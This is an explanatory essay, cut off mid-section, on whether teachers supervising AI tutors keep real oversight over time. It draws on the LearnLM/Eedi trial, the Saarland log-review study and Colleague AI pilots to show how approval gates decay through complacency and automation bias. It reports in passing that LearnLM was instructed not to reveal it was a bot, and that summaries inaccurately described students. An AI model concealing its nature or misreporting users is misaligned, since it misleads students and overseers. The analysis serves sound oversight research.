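# Does keeping a teacher in the loop preserve real oversight of AI tutors over time?

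## What a teacher in the loop is supposed to do

An AI tutor is an AI system that helps a student work through problems, usually by exchanging short text messages. These systems make mistakes, so schools and tutoring companies often assign a teacher or human tutor to watch and correct them, which they call keeping "a teacher in the loop". The phrase covers quite different jobs. EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom* (December 2026) takes it from a study of seven middle school maths teachers who used ChatGPT to personalise word problems and kept stepping in to fix the results. Those teachers were preparing material, whereas a supervising teacher has to correct an AI tutor while a student waits for the next message.

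*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial at five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. Students aged 13 to 15 got help with maths questions on the online platform Eedi from LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, and an experienced teacher read each message the model drafted before the student saw it. One draft asked a student to show how they had found that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2. The teacher changed the 2 to 3, the correct answer, and sent the message. The correction suggests that the student had the right answer and would otherwise have had to defend a wrong one. A later review of the teachers' edits found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, including this one, so the teacher had little reason to expect it.

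A human tutor also edited a draft that had no factual errors. The student had picked the correct option, and the model's draft asked the student to explain in their own words why it was correct. The tutor replaced the question with a one-line explanation so that the student could move on. Whether the draft was a mistake depends on what that student needed at that moment.

In both cases the teacher changed what the student read, which a teacher's presence alone does not guarantee. Nominal oversight requires only that somebody has the job of checking the system, while real oversight requires that this person detects a useful share of the errors and can correct them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It defines human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judges its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and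 severity of harm. It also warns that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

### Four arrangements

Under approval before sending, which the LearnLM trial used, the teacher must accept, edit or replace each AI message before the student sees it. Under live monitoring, the AI replies directly while the teacher watches and can step in. Under review afterwards, the teacher reads logs of finished conversations and gives corrections. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which eight tutors at Saarland University did this for three months.

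A teacher can also set limits in advance. For example, LearnLM's instructions were to ask one question at a time, not to give away the answer, and to let students stop when they wanted to. These limits apply to every conversation without needing the teacher's attention, but they leave difficult decisions to the model. When a student already had the right answer, the instructions allowed the model either to return to the lesson or to "dig deeper", so the tutor who deleted the follow-up question was overruling a choice the instructions permitted.

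In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) sort such arrangements by the person's causal role. A human is "in the loop" when the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution, and "on the loop" when the system produces outputs by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. A school can tell which arrangement it has by checking what the student receives if the teacher does nothing. The student receives nothing if the teacher must approve each message before it is sent, but receives the AI's message if the teacher is only monitoring live.

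Suppose a teacher must approve each of an AI tutor's drafts before a student sees it. The company finds that students wait too long and adds a timer, so that each draft goes out after fifteen seconds unless the teacher objects. The buttons and text on the screen look the same, but drafts no longer need the teacher's approval. Baum and Laux make this point about an older scale of automation levels, which places "the human approves" next to "the human has limited time to veto" as if they differed only in degree.

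Live monitoring, review afterwards and limits set in advance are all forms of the switch, but they differ in what the teacher can still change. Only live monitoring can alter a particular message before it affects the student. Review afterwards and limits shape later conversations. Baum and Laux count limits as correction only if somebody revises them in light of how the system behaves, and limits that nobody can revisit are part of the system's ordinary design.

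They argue that oversight is a corrective role that requires preparation and a real capacity to intervene, so a person who must click "approve" on every output, and does so without judging it, is not an overseer. Faas and colleagues say more bluntly that an approval gate people pass as routine "supplies no oversight at all". On this view, approval before sending can provide no oversight, even though it looks like the strictest of the four arrangements.

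This argument is conceptual and does not measure how often approval becomes routine, and the tutor who changed the 2 to a 3 was working as a gate. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but they worry that someone who has to act before the conversation can continue becomes a working part of the process and loses the distance needed to criticise it. They propose two remedies: having a second, independent person look at patterns across many decisions, and building the system to show the approver where their judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

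### Four conditions, in week one and month three

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met. They reason that a person can reliably reduce a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power), if they know the risk is there and which action would help (epistemic access), if they can decide on that action and carry it through (self-control), and if they want to (fitting intentions). Each condition can be met to different degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

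In an invented example, a school uses a tutoring service in which a teacher approves the AI tutor's messages before they are sent. The school could meet all four in September and stop meeting them by the end of November without anyone deciding to.

In the first week, each teacher handles two chats and rewrites whatever needs rewriting. By the third month, the company has moved to six chats per teacher, so rewriting a message keeps five other students waiting. The edit button still works, and Sterz and colleagues would call editing an unattractive but real option, unless time pressure becomes so extreme that the teacher cannot use it at all. They reserve the term "pseudo-options" for controls that make no difference, such as a broken stop button. In tutoring, the most likely pseudo-option is probably a feedback form after the conversation that nobody ever uses to change the system.

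Teachers' knowledge is at its best just after training, when they have seen examples of the AI's typical mistakes and the topic is one they have taught for years. When the supplier replaces the model, those examples are out of date. Teachers can also lose knowledge gradually as they use the system. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has used an intensive-care warning system for so long that its predictions have reshaped the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger, even when the clinician overrides it. Similarly, a teacher who has read ten thousand hints in one style may start to judge new hints by whether they resemble the old ones rather than by whether they are right.

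Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that no normal person could stay focused on it. Oversight then fails even if the person is willing and well trained. Novelty helps a teacher stay attentive in September, but by November attention is harder to sustain because the teacher has approved several thousand messages that had nothing wrong with them, and may be reviewing more at the end of a full day in the classroom.

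Teachers' motives can shift without anyone becoming lazy or cynical. If teachers must give a written reason whenever they override a draft, a teacher who is unsure has an incentive to let it pass. Sterz and colleagues list this as one way accountability can backfire. They also point to "learned carelessness", a term from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010). When checking less has no bad consequences for a while, people learn that checking less is safe. Sterz and colleagues are unsure whether to class this as a failure of self-control or of intention, but the effect on the student is the same.

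On this account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. A school that gives a teacher six chats, an outdated briefing and no usable way to intervene cannot then fairly blame the teacher for missing the error.

### Complacency, automation bias and deskilling

Research on automation uses three terms for what goes wrong in the person overseeing a system. The terms are easy to confuse, but the problems they describe need different remedies.

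Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Some reduction in checking is sensible when a system is reliable, but a teacher who stops checking the sums in the drafts after three weeks of correct arithmetic, and reads only for tone, has become complacent. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch errors by a decision aid (software that offers a finding, warning or recommendation) when it has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over. A teacher supervising an after-school homework service could face all three conditions on an ordinary day.

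Automation bias means following a system's wrong suggestion (a commission error) or missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error). Experiments such as *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* count the two separately. For example, a teacher might approve an AI tutor's praise for a line of algebra with a dropped minus sign, though she would have circled that line in an exercise book.

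An AI tool's output can change how teachers judge a text, even when they are competent to judge it themselves. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) gave 214 university teachers the same student paper with a report from a fictitious AI detector. Teachers told that 87% of the paper was AI-written gave it lower marks than those told 7%, and rated its originality and logical structure lower. The experiment used a single paper and a deliberately extreme contrast, and only 16 of the teachers had ever used such a detector, so the size of the effect may differ with a familiar tool.

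Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over the work. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on physicians, summarises the usual explanation, which is that people who move from doing a task to supervising it get fewer chances to repeat it, make mistakes and correct them. A teacher who has approved hints on simultaneous equations all year may struggle to write one when the system is down, or to identify the misconception behind a student's odd answer. A reminder to pay attention will not help a deskilled teacher, who, unlike a complacent one, misses the error even when looking carefully.

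### Counting what the teacher catches

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of trouble among many cases that are fine. This gives two measures of how well a reviewer is doing. The catch rate, which medical studies call sensitivity, is the share of AI errors that the reviewer detects. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer treats as faulty. A third measure, the approval rate, is the share of all outputs that the reviewer passes unchanged, and it is the only one of the three that software records automatically.

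The table shows three invented teachers who each review 1,000 messages, of which 40 contain an error.

| | Errors corrected (of 40) | Sound messages changed (of 960) | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Approval rate | Errors that reach students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 30 | 20 | 75% | 2.1% | 95% | 10 |
| Teacher B | 5 | 45 | 12.5% | 4.7% | 95% | 35 |
| Teacher C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40 |

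Teachers A and B have the same approval rate, but B lets through three and a half times as many errors. Teacher C approves every message without reading it and is still right 96% of the time, because 96% of the messages are fine. A high approval rate may therefore mean that the AI is good, that the teacher has stopped looking, or some of each. Edits made for taste make the rate even harder to interpret, since deleting an emoji lowers it without fixing an error.

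To measure the catch rate, someone has to determine independently which messages were wrong, because the software does not record this. One way is to use planted errors, which are known mistakes that the school puts into the review queue and blocks from reaching students.

### Why clinicians, and where the comparison is weak

Few studies follow supervising teachers for months, so much of the evidence on how their checking changes has to come from other kinds of work. In *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, Qadir and Mumtaz (2026) draw on aviation and industrial control to predict how learners will treat AI tutors. Clinicians are a closer match for supervising teachers. A radiologist who reads scans with a decision aid is an independently trained expert who works under time pressure and checks a machine that is usually right, one case after another.

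Medicine also keeps records that can show who was right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of physicians working with AI, describes a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants. The researchers counted both the cancers found at screening and those that surfaced between screening rounds, so they could later check what the readers had missed. Schools have no comparable way to find out at the end of the year which hints were wrong.

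The medical evidence is not fully settled, though. According to Sánchez, the evidence that AI helps clinicians detect disease comes from randomised trials, while the evidence that relying on it harms their performance comes from single studies or weaker designs. The strong results also concern bounded tasks, such as finding a lesion in an image. For open-ended diagnostic reasoning, Sánchez found only one randomised trial, in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Choosing what to tell a confused student looks more like open-ended diagnosis, for which there is the least evidence.

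Tutoring also differs from medicine in that many of its faults are matters of judgement, whereas a scan either shows a cancer or does not, even if nobody knows until later. The question that the LearnLM tutor deleted is one example, and one Saarland tutor said that giving feedback on the AI felt "like giving an opinion". Two good teachers may disagree about a draft, so the school has to decide what counts as an error before anyone can compute a catch rate.

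A single tutoring error also does far less harm than a missed tumour. Lighter checking can therefore be reasonable in tutoring where it would be negligent in a hospital, and a drop in checking that would be complacent in a radiologist may not be complacent in a teacher. But one AI tutor talks to many students, so a fault that recurs in every conversation about negative numbers does more harm in total than one teacher's slip.

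The third difference is that conversations unfold over many turns, about eight in a typical supervised LearnLM session. This makes some errors harder to spot, because a message can be flawless by itself but wrong for a student who said three turns earlier that they had never met a term it uses. The teacher therefore has to keep the whole conversation in mind, possibly for several students at once. But a missed error can still be corrected if the student objects or the teacher notices the confusion two messages later, whereas a radiologist who passes a scan as clear may get no second look until the next screening round. For these reasons, a catch rate measured on single images is a poor guide to the rate a school should expect from its teachers. The way that rate changes as the machine keeps proving reliable is more likely to apply to tutoring, because it depends mainly on the person checking.

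## What studies of teachers supervising AI tutors have recorded

The LearnLM trial and the Saarland study both followed teachers through weeks of supervising an AI tutor. In the LearnLM trial, the platform stored every draft and what the teacher did with it. In the Saarland study, researchers repeatedly asked the supervising tutors what the work was like, and the answers show what they came to dislike about it. Neither study counted the errors that teachers missed, so neither can show what share of errors they caught.

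### What the LearnLM trial tested

The trial ran for seven weeks, from 13 May to 30 June 2025, with 165 students and 17 tutors. All the tutors were qualified teachers, and ten had taught for more than ten years. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that researchers randomly assigned 91 students to pre-written hints and 74 to live tutoring by chat. Whenever one of the 74 got the first question of a short unit wrong, a chat opened, and the platform chose at random whether the tutor would write the messages alone or supervise LearnLM. A tutor could do both within the same hour. The student's screen looked the same either way, and LearnLM was instructed not to reveal that it was a bot, although students had been warned beforehand that their tutors might use AI.

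The table gives the estimated success rates, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. According to the analysis, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

| Outcome after the help | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right on the second try | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Any further question in the unit right | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
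| First question of the next unit right | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

Both kinds of live tutoring were clearly better than the hints at fixing the original mistake, and they were about equally effective. The last row drew more attention because it measures whether students could use what they had learned on a new topic. Students did 5.5 percentage points better after a supervised LearnLM session than after a session with a human tutor alone, with a credible interval of −1.4 to +12.4 points, which includes zero. The estimated probability that supervised LearnLM was better is 93.6%. A benefit is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain, and the result covers only students who went on to the next unit on the same day.

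These figures do not show what the supervision contributed, because no student in the trial received LearnLM's messages unchecked. A reader commenting on Eedi's own account of the trial, *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children*, objected that each student was "essentially getting the benefit of two tutors", the model and a qualified teacher. If the teachers had approved every draft without reading it, the results might have been worse or much the same. Finding out would require a third group whose messages nobody checked, which a school might reasonably refuse to allow.

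The tutors thought their interventions mattered. All five tutors interviewed described stepping in because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had run out of patience. Their accounts are plausible, but they are the tutors' own view of what would have happened if they hadn't stepped in.

### What the approvals show

The tutors sent 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) exactly as LearnLM had written them and changed the other 926. The trial's headline approval figure of 76.4% also includes drafts in which a tutor changed only one or two characters, nearly always an emoji. The median change was 59 characters. These edits indicate that the tutors, as a group, were not approving drafts without reading them.

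The research team sorted the 926 changes by their apparent purpose. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, made a first pass, researchers revised the categories, and two tutors then checked each pair of messages. About 410 of the changes (44.3%) adjusted the pacing, usually to let a student move on after finding the answer. Another 181 or so (19.5%) adjusted the tone. One tutor wanted to greet a student she had already helped twice, but LearnLM could not draft such a greeting because its instructions contained nothing about earlier sessions.

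The remaining large group of edits, about 311 of the 926 changed drafts (33.6%), made a message clearer or more accurate in its context. For example, LearnLM asked a student who was reading a graph what subtracting 0 from 20 "tells you in this context", and the tutor asked instead how many students were in the class. LearnLM's arithmetic was correct, but its question was probably too vague to help. The team counted factual errors in only five of the changed drafts, so nearly all of these clarity edits fixed problems that checking against an answer key would not catch.

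The figure of 74.4% is as ambiguous as the approval rates of the invented teachers A and B. Suppose that a share *e* of the drafts is faulty, that the teacher catches a share *c* of the faulty drafts, and that the teacher needlessly changes a share *f* of the sound ones. The approval rate is then:

(1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *c*)

The tutors' 74.4% approval rate doesn't show how many of LearnLM's faulty drafts they caught. As a hypothetical example, if a fifth of the drafts had some fault, a team that caught every fault and needlessly changed 7% of the sound drafts would approve 74.4% of all drafts. A team that caught 40% of the faults and needlessly changed 22% of the sound drafts would have the same approval rate, but would have sent students about 434 faulty messages. The rate also averages over 17 people, some of whom may have approved nearly everything.

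### Where the five factual errors came from

A count of the AI's errors would help distinguish between these possibilities, and the five factual errors mentioned earlier seem to provide one. Eedi presents them as "only 0.1% factual errors across 3,617 AI-generated messages". A school would conclude from this that LearnLM gets a fact wrong about once in every 700 messages.

The appendix to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a narrower check, in which tutors flagged factual errors while sorting the drafts that somebody had changed. The team counted the 2,691 approved drafts but did not put them through the same process. Elsewhere, the team calls this work an audit of the full set of messages and divides the five errors by all 3,617 drafts.

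The count could include an error only if a tutor had already changed the message containing it. The tutors corrected all five errors counted, but a catch rate calculated from this count would be 100% no matter how many errors they had missed. If one in a thousand approved drafts contained a factual error, about three errors reached students and the tutors caught five out of eight. If one in a hundred did, about 27 reached students and the tutors caught five out of 32.

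The true number is probably low. The questions were multiple-choice maths with one right answer, and Eedi's platform gave LearnLM each question, the student's wrong answer, the likely misconception and an explanation of the correct answer. Students also did well on their second attempts, which would be surprising if many of the approved messages had misled them. But an AI tutor that helps with whatever homework a student pastes in has no answer key, so a school using one should not expect the 0.1% figure from Eedi's platform to carry over.

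The five errors also show how small a mistake a tutor may have to notice. One draft contained a stray word in Chinese characters. Another referred to three numbers, which the tutor corrected to two, and a third attributed the answer "Certain" to a student, which the tutor corrected to "Impossible". Three of the five corrections changed four characters or fewer. When a tutor changed a highest common factor from 2 to 3, as described earlier, the correction altered one character, no more than deleting a smiley would, so the 76.4% figure includes it as an approval with a trivial edit.

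A teacher who had not taken part could still read a random sample of the approved drafts and mark the errors, since the platform already holds the messages.

### Seven weeks without a trend

The team published one approval rate for the whole trial, so readers cannot tell whether the tutors checked differently in late June than in mid-May. The platform logged every draft and decision, so Eedi could produce weekly figures. Interpreting them would also require a test such as planting errors in some drafts, since a rising approval rate might only mean that tutors had come to prefer LearnLM's style to their own.

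The workload was also light. If the 3,617 drafts were spread evenly, each tutor reviewed about 213 in seven weeks, or roughly 30 a week, and wrote messages unaided in between. This is very different from the work of a teacher who approves several hundred drafts a day and does little else. The researchers later ran a small simulation of how many chats a supervising tutor can handle at once, but it was too short to show any effects of fatigue.

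Tutors' average comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5, with an estimated 90% probability that the increase was real. One tutor said she was "disappointed" to get a session without the AI's suggestions. These changes would be worth following up in a study of complacency, but they don't show that the tutors read any less carefully, since comfort would also be expected to grow if LearnLM was good.

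Eedi has announced a large US trial with the education company Imagine Learning for 2026, and another in the UK. Either trial would be much more informative about oversight if researchers recorded each tutor's weekly approval rate and checked a sample of approved messages.

### When the AI advises and the human writes

Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Tutor CoPilot*, tested a system in which the AI assists a human tutor instead of tutoring under a teacher's supervision. The tutor writes to the student and can press a button to see three suggested replies, each based on a different teaching strategy. The tutor can edit a suggestion, ask for another or ignore them all.

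The researchers gave a random half of 783 tutors access to the tool for about seven weeks in spring 2024. The tutors worked for FEV Tutor, which teaches by chat, and their students were in grades 3 to 6 in a school district in the southern United States. Across 4,136 sessions, students passed a short end-of-lesson quiz 66% of the time when their tutor had access to the tool and 62% when the tutor did not. The gain was larger among the tutors the company had rated lowest, whose students passed 65% of the time with tool access and 56% without. The researchers found no significant effect on end-of-year maths tests, but most students had met few tutors with the tool, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

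In their messages, tutors with access were also more likely to ask students to explain their reasoning and less likely to offer generic encouragement such as "That's a good try!". This fits with the tool having improved the teaching, but the trial tested access to the tool as a whole, so it does not show that any one strategy caused the gain.

Tutors used Tutor CoPilot in only about 29% of the sessions in which they had it. In the rest, students got an ordinary lesson from a human tutor. In the LearnLM trial, by contrast, the AI's draft was already on the screen, and approving it was the quickest way to answer a student. Tutor CoPilot requires the tutor to press a button, so when a tutor loses interest and stops pressing it, neither the AI's mistakes nor its good ideas reach students.

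Automation bias is still possible, since a busy tutor can press the button and send the first suggestion. Some tutors complained that the suggestions were "too smart" for the student's grade and needed simplifying, so at least those tutors read them critically. Wang and colleagues mention human oversight as a way to limit language models' errors, but their trial measured students' quiz results and tutors' language, and did not count the bad suggestions that tutors sent or rejected. A tutoring company that cites the four-point gain as evidence for its supervised AI tutor is relying on a study of people who tutored students with AI suggestions, which is a different job from supervising an AI tutor.

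### Three months of reading logs

In the Saarland study, Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course whose 159 students worked through weekly exercises with a chat assistant called ALA. Besides teaching tutorials and marking exercises, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how ALA should have behaved. Tutors saw ALA's messages only after the students had read them. The students produced 2,493 interactions over the term, far more than the tutors could read, and most went unreviewed.

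One researcher sat in on twelve weekly staff meetings. The team also ran workshops in weeks 6 and 12 and gave the tutors four questionnaires. Eight tutors were too few for statistical tests on the questionnaires, so the findings come mainly from what the tutors said.

The eight tutors said the work was boring. Six described it as repetitive in the first workshop and all eight did in the second, using words such as "tedious" and "like a chore". They brought up the task less and less in the weekly meetings as the term went on. Yet they considered the workload manageable, and the minimum was only five conversations a week. One tutor's complaint was that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", not that it took too much time. If five conversations a week can feel tedious, cutting a supervising teacher's caseload may not be enough to keep the teacher interested.

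Part of the problem was that the tutors could not see what their feedback achieved. The lecturer wanted to establish how good the feedback was before letting it affect students, so the researchers used it only once, in week 9, to revise ALA's instructions. The new instructions called for shorter explanations and for hints that gave less away. Until then, the feedback had changed nothing that students would notice, and a tutor who spotted a bad explanation had no way to stop ALA from giving it again. In the first workshop, seven tutors said they were unsure whether their feedback made any difference. In the second, all eight were unsure, even after the revision.

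The tutors also did not know what standard to aim for. One realised they had criticised ALA for something in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. In the first workshop, tutors mostly put this down to the task being subjective, but by the second they were asking for a common standard, partly out of fairness. Faas and colleagues argue that better software could not have solved this, because nobody had decided how ALA should behave. An interface can show tutors where they disagree, but someone responsible for the course has to make that decision.

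In questionnaires, only one tutor reported feeling more capable in week 9 than in week 5, and some reported feeling less capable.

In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes, which the table describes.

| Change | What it offered tutors | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | A way to choose chats to review, for example by length | Among the most valued; made the work less monotonous |
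| Peer sharing | A page for posting chats with comments for other tutors | Among the most valued; gave tutors a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Comments on the tutors' own reviews | Useful, but tutors wanted comments sooner and more often |
| Revision of ALA's instructions | A visible result of their earlier feedback | Welcome, but a single revision left tutors unsure of their impact |
| Messages to students | A way to correct a misconception or an AI mistake directly | Allowed more targeted corrections; created little connection, because students were anonymous and could not reply |
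| Save for later | A way to mark a chat and return to it | Tutors said little about it; one used it to take hard cases to colleagues |

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors reported a stronger sense of mastery. This is encouraging, but they had only about three weeks with the new interface, there was no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from novelty. The tutors rated the work as somewhat less tolerable over the term, perhaps because their own courses were getting busier.

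The study measured how the work felt to tutors and did not test whether they caught more of ALA's errors. A tool could make the work feel better without helping them catch more. Tutors liked the conversation filter because it let them pick the chats that interested them, so they may all skip a dull chat that contains a wrong formula. A school that offers such a filter should probably also assign each reviewer a few conversations at random.

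Several tutors said the benefit of the task was learning from ALA's answers. Three of the five tutors interviewed in the LearnLM trial said much the same, and one compared it to watching another teacher. The LearnLM team reports this as professional growth, and it may well be. Faas and colleagues think it carries the risk described earlier, that people who learn from a system start to judge it by its own standards.

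### Chat logs that teachers may or may not open

The Saarland tutors had a weekly minimum, which ensured that some of the logs were opened. Many classroom teachers would have to find the time themselves, and software companies try to help by summarising the conversations. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-week pilot of one such product, Colleague AI, with 21 teachers and more than 600 students in Washington State. The research team included staff of the company that makes the product. Teachers could read every chat in full, and they also saw a short summary of each student's conversation and a list of the class's most common questions.

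The teachers rated more than 140 of the conversation summaries. Half needed no changes in accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity or usefulness. Clarity scored best, at 90%, but the teachers judged only about two-thirds of the summaries fully accurate. The rest had at least a minor problem with the facts of the conversation, and a teacher reading only the summaries could not tell which ones these were. The summaries also had trouble with conversations in which students were frustrated with the AI, which a supervising teacher would particularly want to know about.

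A related feature reported on each student's progress. When some curious students spent their time testing what the AI could do, it tended to describe them as less engaged and in need of extra academic support. Teachers recognised the mistake because they knew the students, but a remote tutor who had never met them might have believed the report.

Teachers in this pilot supervised in person as well as through the logs. They reported better conversations when they walked around the room, showed students how to use the tool and tied the chat to a piece of work. Where the teacher was less involved, students were more likely to treat the AI as entertainment or give up on it. An after-school service would lack this in-person supervision.

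The pilot's findings cover the quality of the summaries but not how often teachers would open a log in an ordinary term. The teachers had volunteered, were paid and had agreed to spend five to ten hours a week on the study, so their habits would be a poor guide to ordinary use. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, an August 2026 brief from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, lists "the depth of unmonitored interaction" among the things schools should evaluate before giving students direct access to an AI tool. It also notes that published research on AI tutoring lags behind its use in schools.

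A school can check on its own platform what share of conversations any adult has opened. That share limits how many errors teachers can find by reviewing conversations afterwards. If teachers open one conversation in twenty, and their choice is unrelated to where the errors are, they will find about 5% of the errors at best.

### Teachers reviewing AI grades

Grading should be easier to supervise than conversation, because the teacher usually has a marking scheme to check against. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 19 teachers in the same Washington pilot tried an AI grading tool on 936 pieces of student work. The AI graded a median of 92.2% of submitted work. Teachers could show students the AI's feedback immediately or hold it back, but either way they were supposed to review it and return their own feedback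 and grades.

Thirteen teachers answered a survey about the results. Of these, 57% said the feedback was clear and usable, 24% called it vague or unhelpful, and 18% said it was incorrect or misleading. These are percentages of teachers and do not measure what share of grades were wrong. The responses show that some teachers were finding faults, but they leave out any faults the teachers overlooked.

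The AI marking errors that teachers described were fairly easy to spot. A marine biology teacher found that the AI had scored some students out of 20 on a 10-point assessment, which is visible from the scores alone. An engineering teacher found deductions for things that were not in the marking scheme, which can be seen by checking the deductions against the scheme. An essay mark that is two points too generous is harder to detect, because the only sure way to find it is to mark the essay again, and the AI was supposed to save teachers that work.

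More than 60% of the teachers used the AI-written marking schemes, most of them after minor changes, and none reported making major changes. Like LearnLM's approval rate, this result is hard to interpret. The schemes may have been good, or teachers who started from a finished draft may have corrected its wording without considering whether they would have assessed something else.

Students caught some of the problems themselves. An English teacher's students were confused when the AI praised their work but gave it a low score, and they asked her whether the grade was right. They could see the contradiction and had a reason to complain. A student who receives a wrong hint about negative numbers is much less likely to object, because anyone who could spot the mistake would probably not have needed the hint.

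## Deciding what the teacher must catch and what powers the teacher needs

Supervision has to start with a list of the errors the teacher is responsible for catching. "Check the AI's messages" is too vague an instruction, because some errors are visible in a single message, others appear only in a month of logs, and the teacher is not always the best person to judge them. The list below draws on the edits tutors made in the LearnLM trial and on England's official product safety standards for AI in schools, *Generative AI*, last updated in January 2026.

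| Error | Does one message show it? | Who can judge it | What a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual mistake | Usually, if the question and the student's work are on screen | Anyone who knows the subject | The student learns something false or abandons a right answer |
| Giving the answer away | Only partly, since it depends on what the student has tried | A teacher who can see the earlier messages | The student finishes the exercise without learning the method |
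| Misreading the student's misconception | Rarely | A teacher of the subject who can see the student's working | The misconception survives into later topics |
| Wrong pace or tone | Sometimes for tone, seldom for pace | A teacher, ideally one who knows the student | Usually some frustration, but the student may give up |
| Missed sign that a child is at risk | Sometimes, in the student's own message | The school's safeguarding lead | Possibly serious and irreversible harm |
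| Fault across many conversations | No | Someone who can search all the logs | A small harm to many students, or a steady harm to one |

Factual mistakes are the easiest to define, since two competent teachers will nearly always agree about them. Giving the answer away is harder to define. Under England's standards, products should start with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt. A teacher who sees only the AI's latest draft can't tell whether the student has made that attempt. The standards also warn against "persistent questioning" that has no clear teaching purpose, because it artificially prolongs use. An AI tutor can therefore go wrong by explaining too much or by refusing to explain. In the LearnLM trial, the tutors' most common edits dealt with pacing, so if they had been told to watch only for answers given away, they would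 have missed much of what they fixed.

A hint can also be correct and still miss the student's misconception. Suppose a student says that 0.35 is bigger than 0.4, and the AI tutor advises lining up the decimal points and comparing the digits from the left. That method gives the right answer, but the student probably thinks 0.35 is bigger because 35 is bigger than 4, and needs to see that 0.4 is the same as 0.40. Checking the hint against an answer key won't reveal this problem, so the teacher has to recognise the mistake behind the student's answer.

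Some faults of tone that the standards rule out are clear from a single message, such as flattery, unjustified confidence, and using guilt or fear to motivate students. Other judgments depend on the student, such as whether a third question is one too many.

Signs that a child is at risk need separate treatment because they usually appear in what the student writes, which a teacher checking the AI's drafts for mistakes may only skim. The standards call for products to detect signs of distress, such as mentions of self-harm, phrases like "no one will help" and spikes in night-time use, and to alert the safeguarding lead (the staff member responsible for child protection). These alerts are useful, but they can also lead to automation bias, where a teacher assumes a child is fine because there was no alert. Teachers should therefore report anything worrying, whether or not the software has flagged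 it, and leave the assessment to the safeguarding lead. Weekly log reviews are too slow, because a teacher could find a disclosure six days late.

Even a careful teacher can easily overlook a fault that recurs across many conversations. Suppose an AI tutor gives a misleading hint in 2% of its conversations about negative numbers. A teacher who reads 20 of those conversations a week will see the hint about once every two and a half weeks, and may correct it each time as an isolated mistake. If the service holds 1,000 such conversations a week, about 20 students a week receive the hint. Someone, such as the head of maths, has to be responsible for catching this kind of error and have access to all the logs.

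A list of errors also leaves out the good things a teacher might have done. In *What do teachers do that AI tutors cannot?* (2026), published by the teachers' union federation Education International, Punya Mishra recalls a fourth-grade science teacher who noticed a pupil's interest in the subject and told the pupil's mother. An AI tutor could answer every question correctly without anyone noticing such an interest. A school that wants supervising teachers to look for it should say so and give them time, because checking for errors will not reveal it.

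### Writing the standard down

The school needs a written definition of each kind of error, because otherwise nobody can count the errors a teacher missed. Suppose a batch of messages contains 8 factual mistakes and 40 hints that give too much away, and the teacher corrects 6 of the mistakes and 10 of the hints. If only factual mistakes count as errors, the teacher's catch rate is 75%, and the 10 corrected hints are false alarms. If both kinds count, the teacher caught 16 of 48 errors, or 33%. A tutoring company that had not defined errors beforehand could report either figure.

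Reviewers also contradict each other, and sometimes themselves, as one of the Saarland tutors discovered. An instruction like "Don't give too much away" will not prevent these contradictions. A more usable rule would let the AI tutor show a full solution after two genuine attempts, not counting random numbers typed in. The school could add an example that just passes and one that just fails.

Two teachers can test the draft standard by separately marking the same twenty conversations. Where they disagree, someone responsible for the course either tightens the rule or decides that both responses are acceptable. The standard should also separate errors a teacher must correct from matters of preference a teacher may edit.

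The document should also state what the teacher is not responsible for. Under England's standards, the product itself should filter harmful content and resist "jailbreaking", which means tricking a system into producing prohibited material. A teacher who notices such a failure should report it, but the supplier is responsible for preventing it.

### The powers to act on an error

A teacher who has to deal with these errors needs four powers, and the school cannot grant all of them alone.

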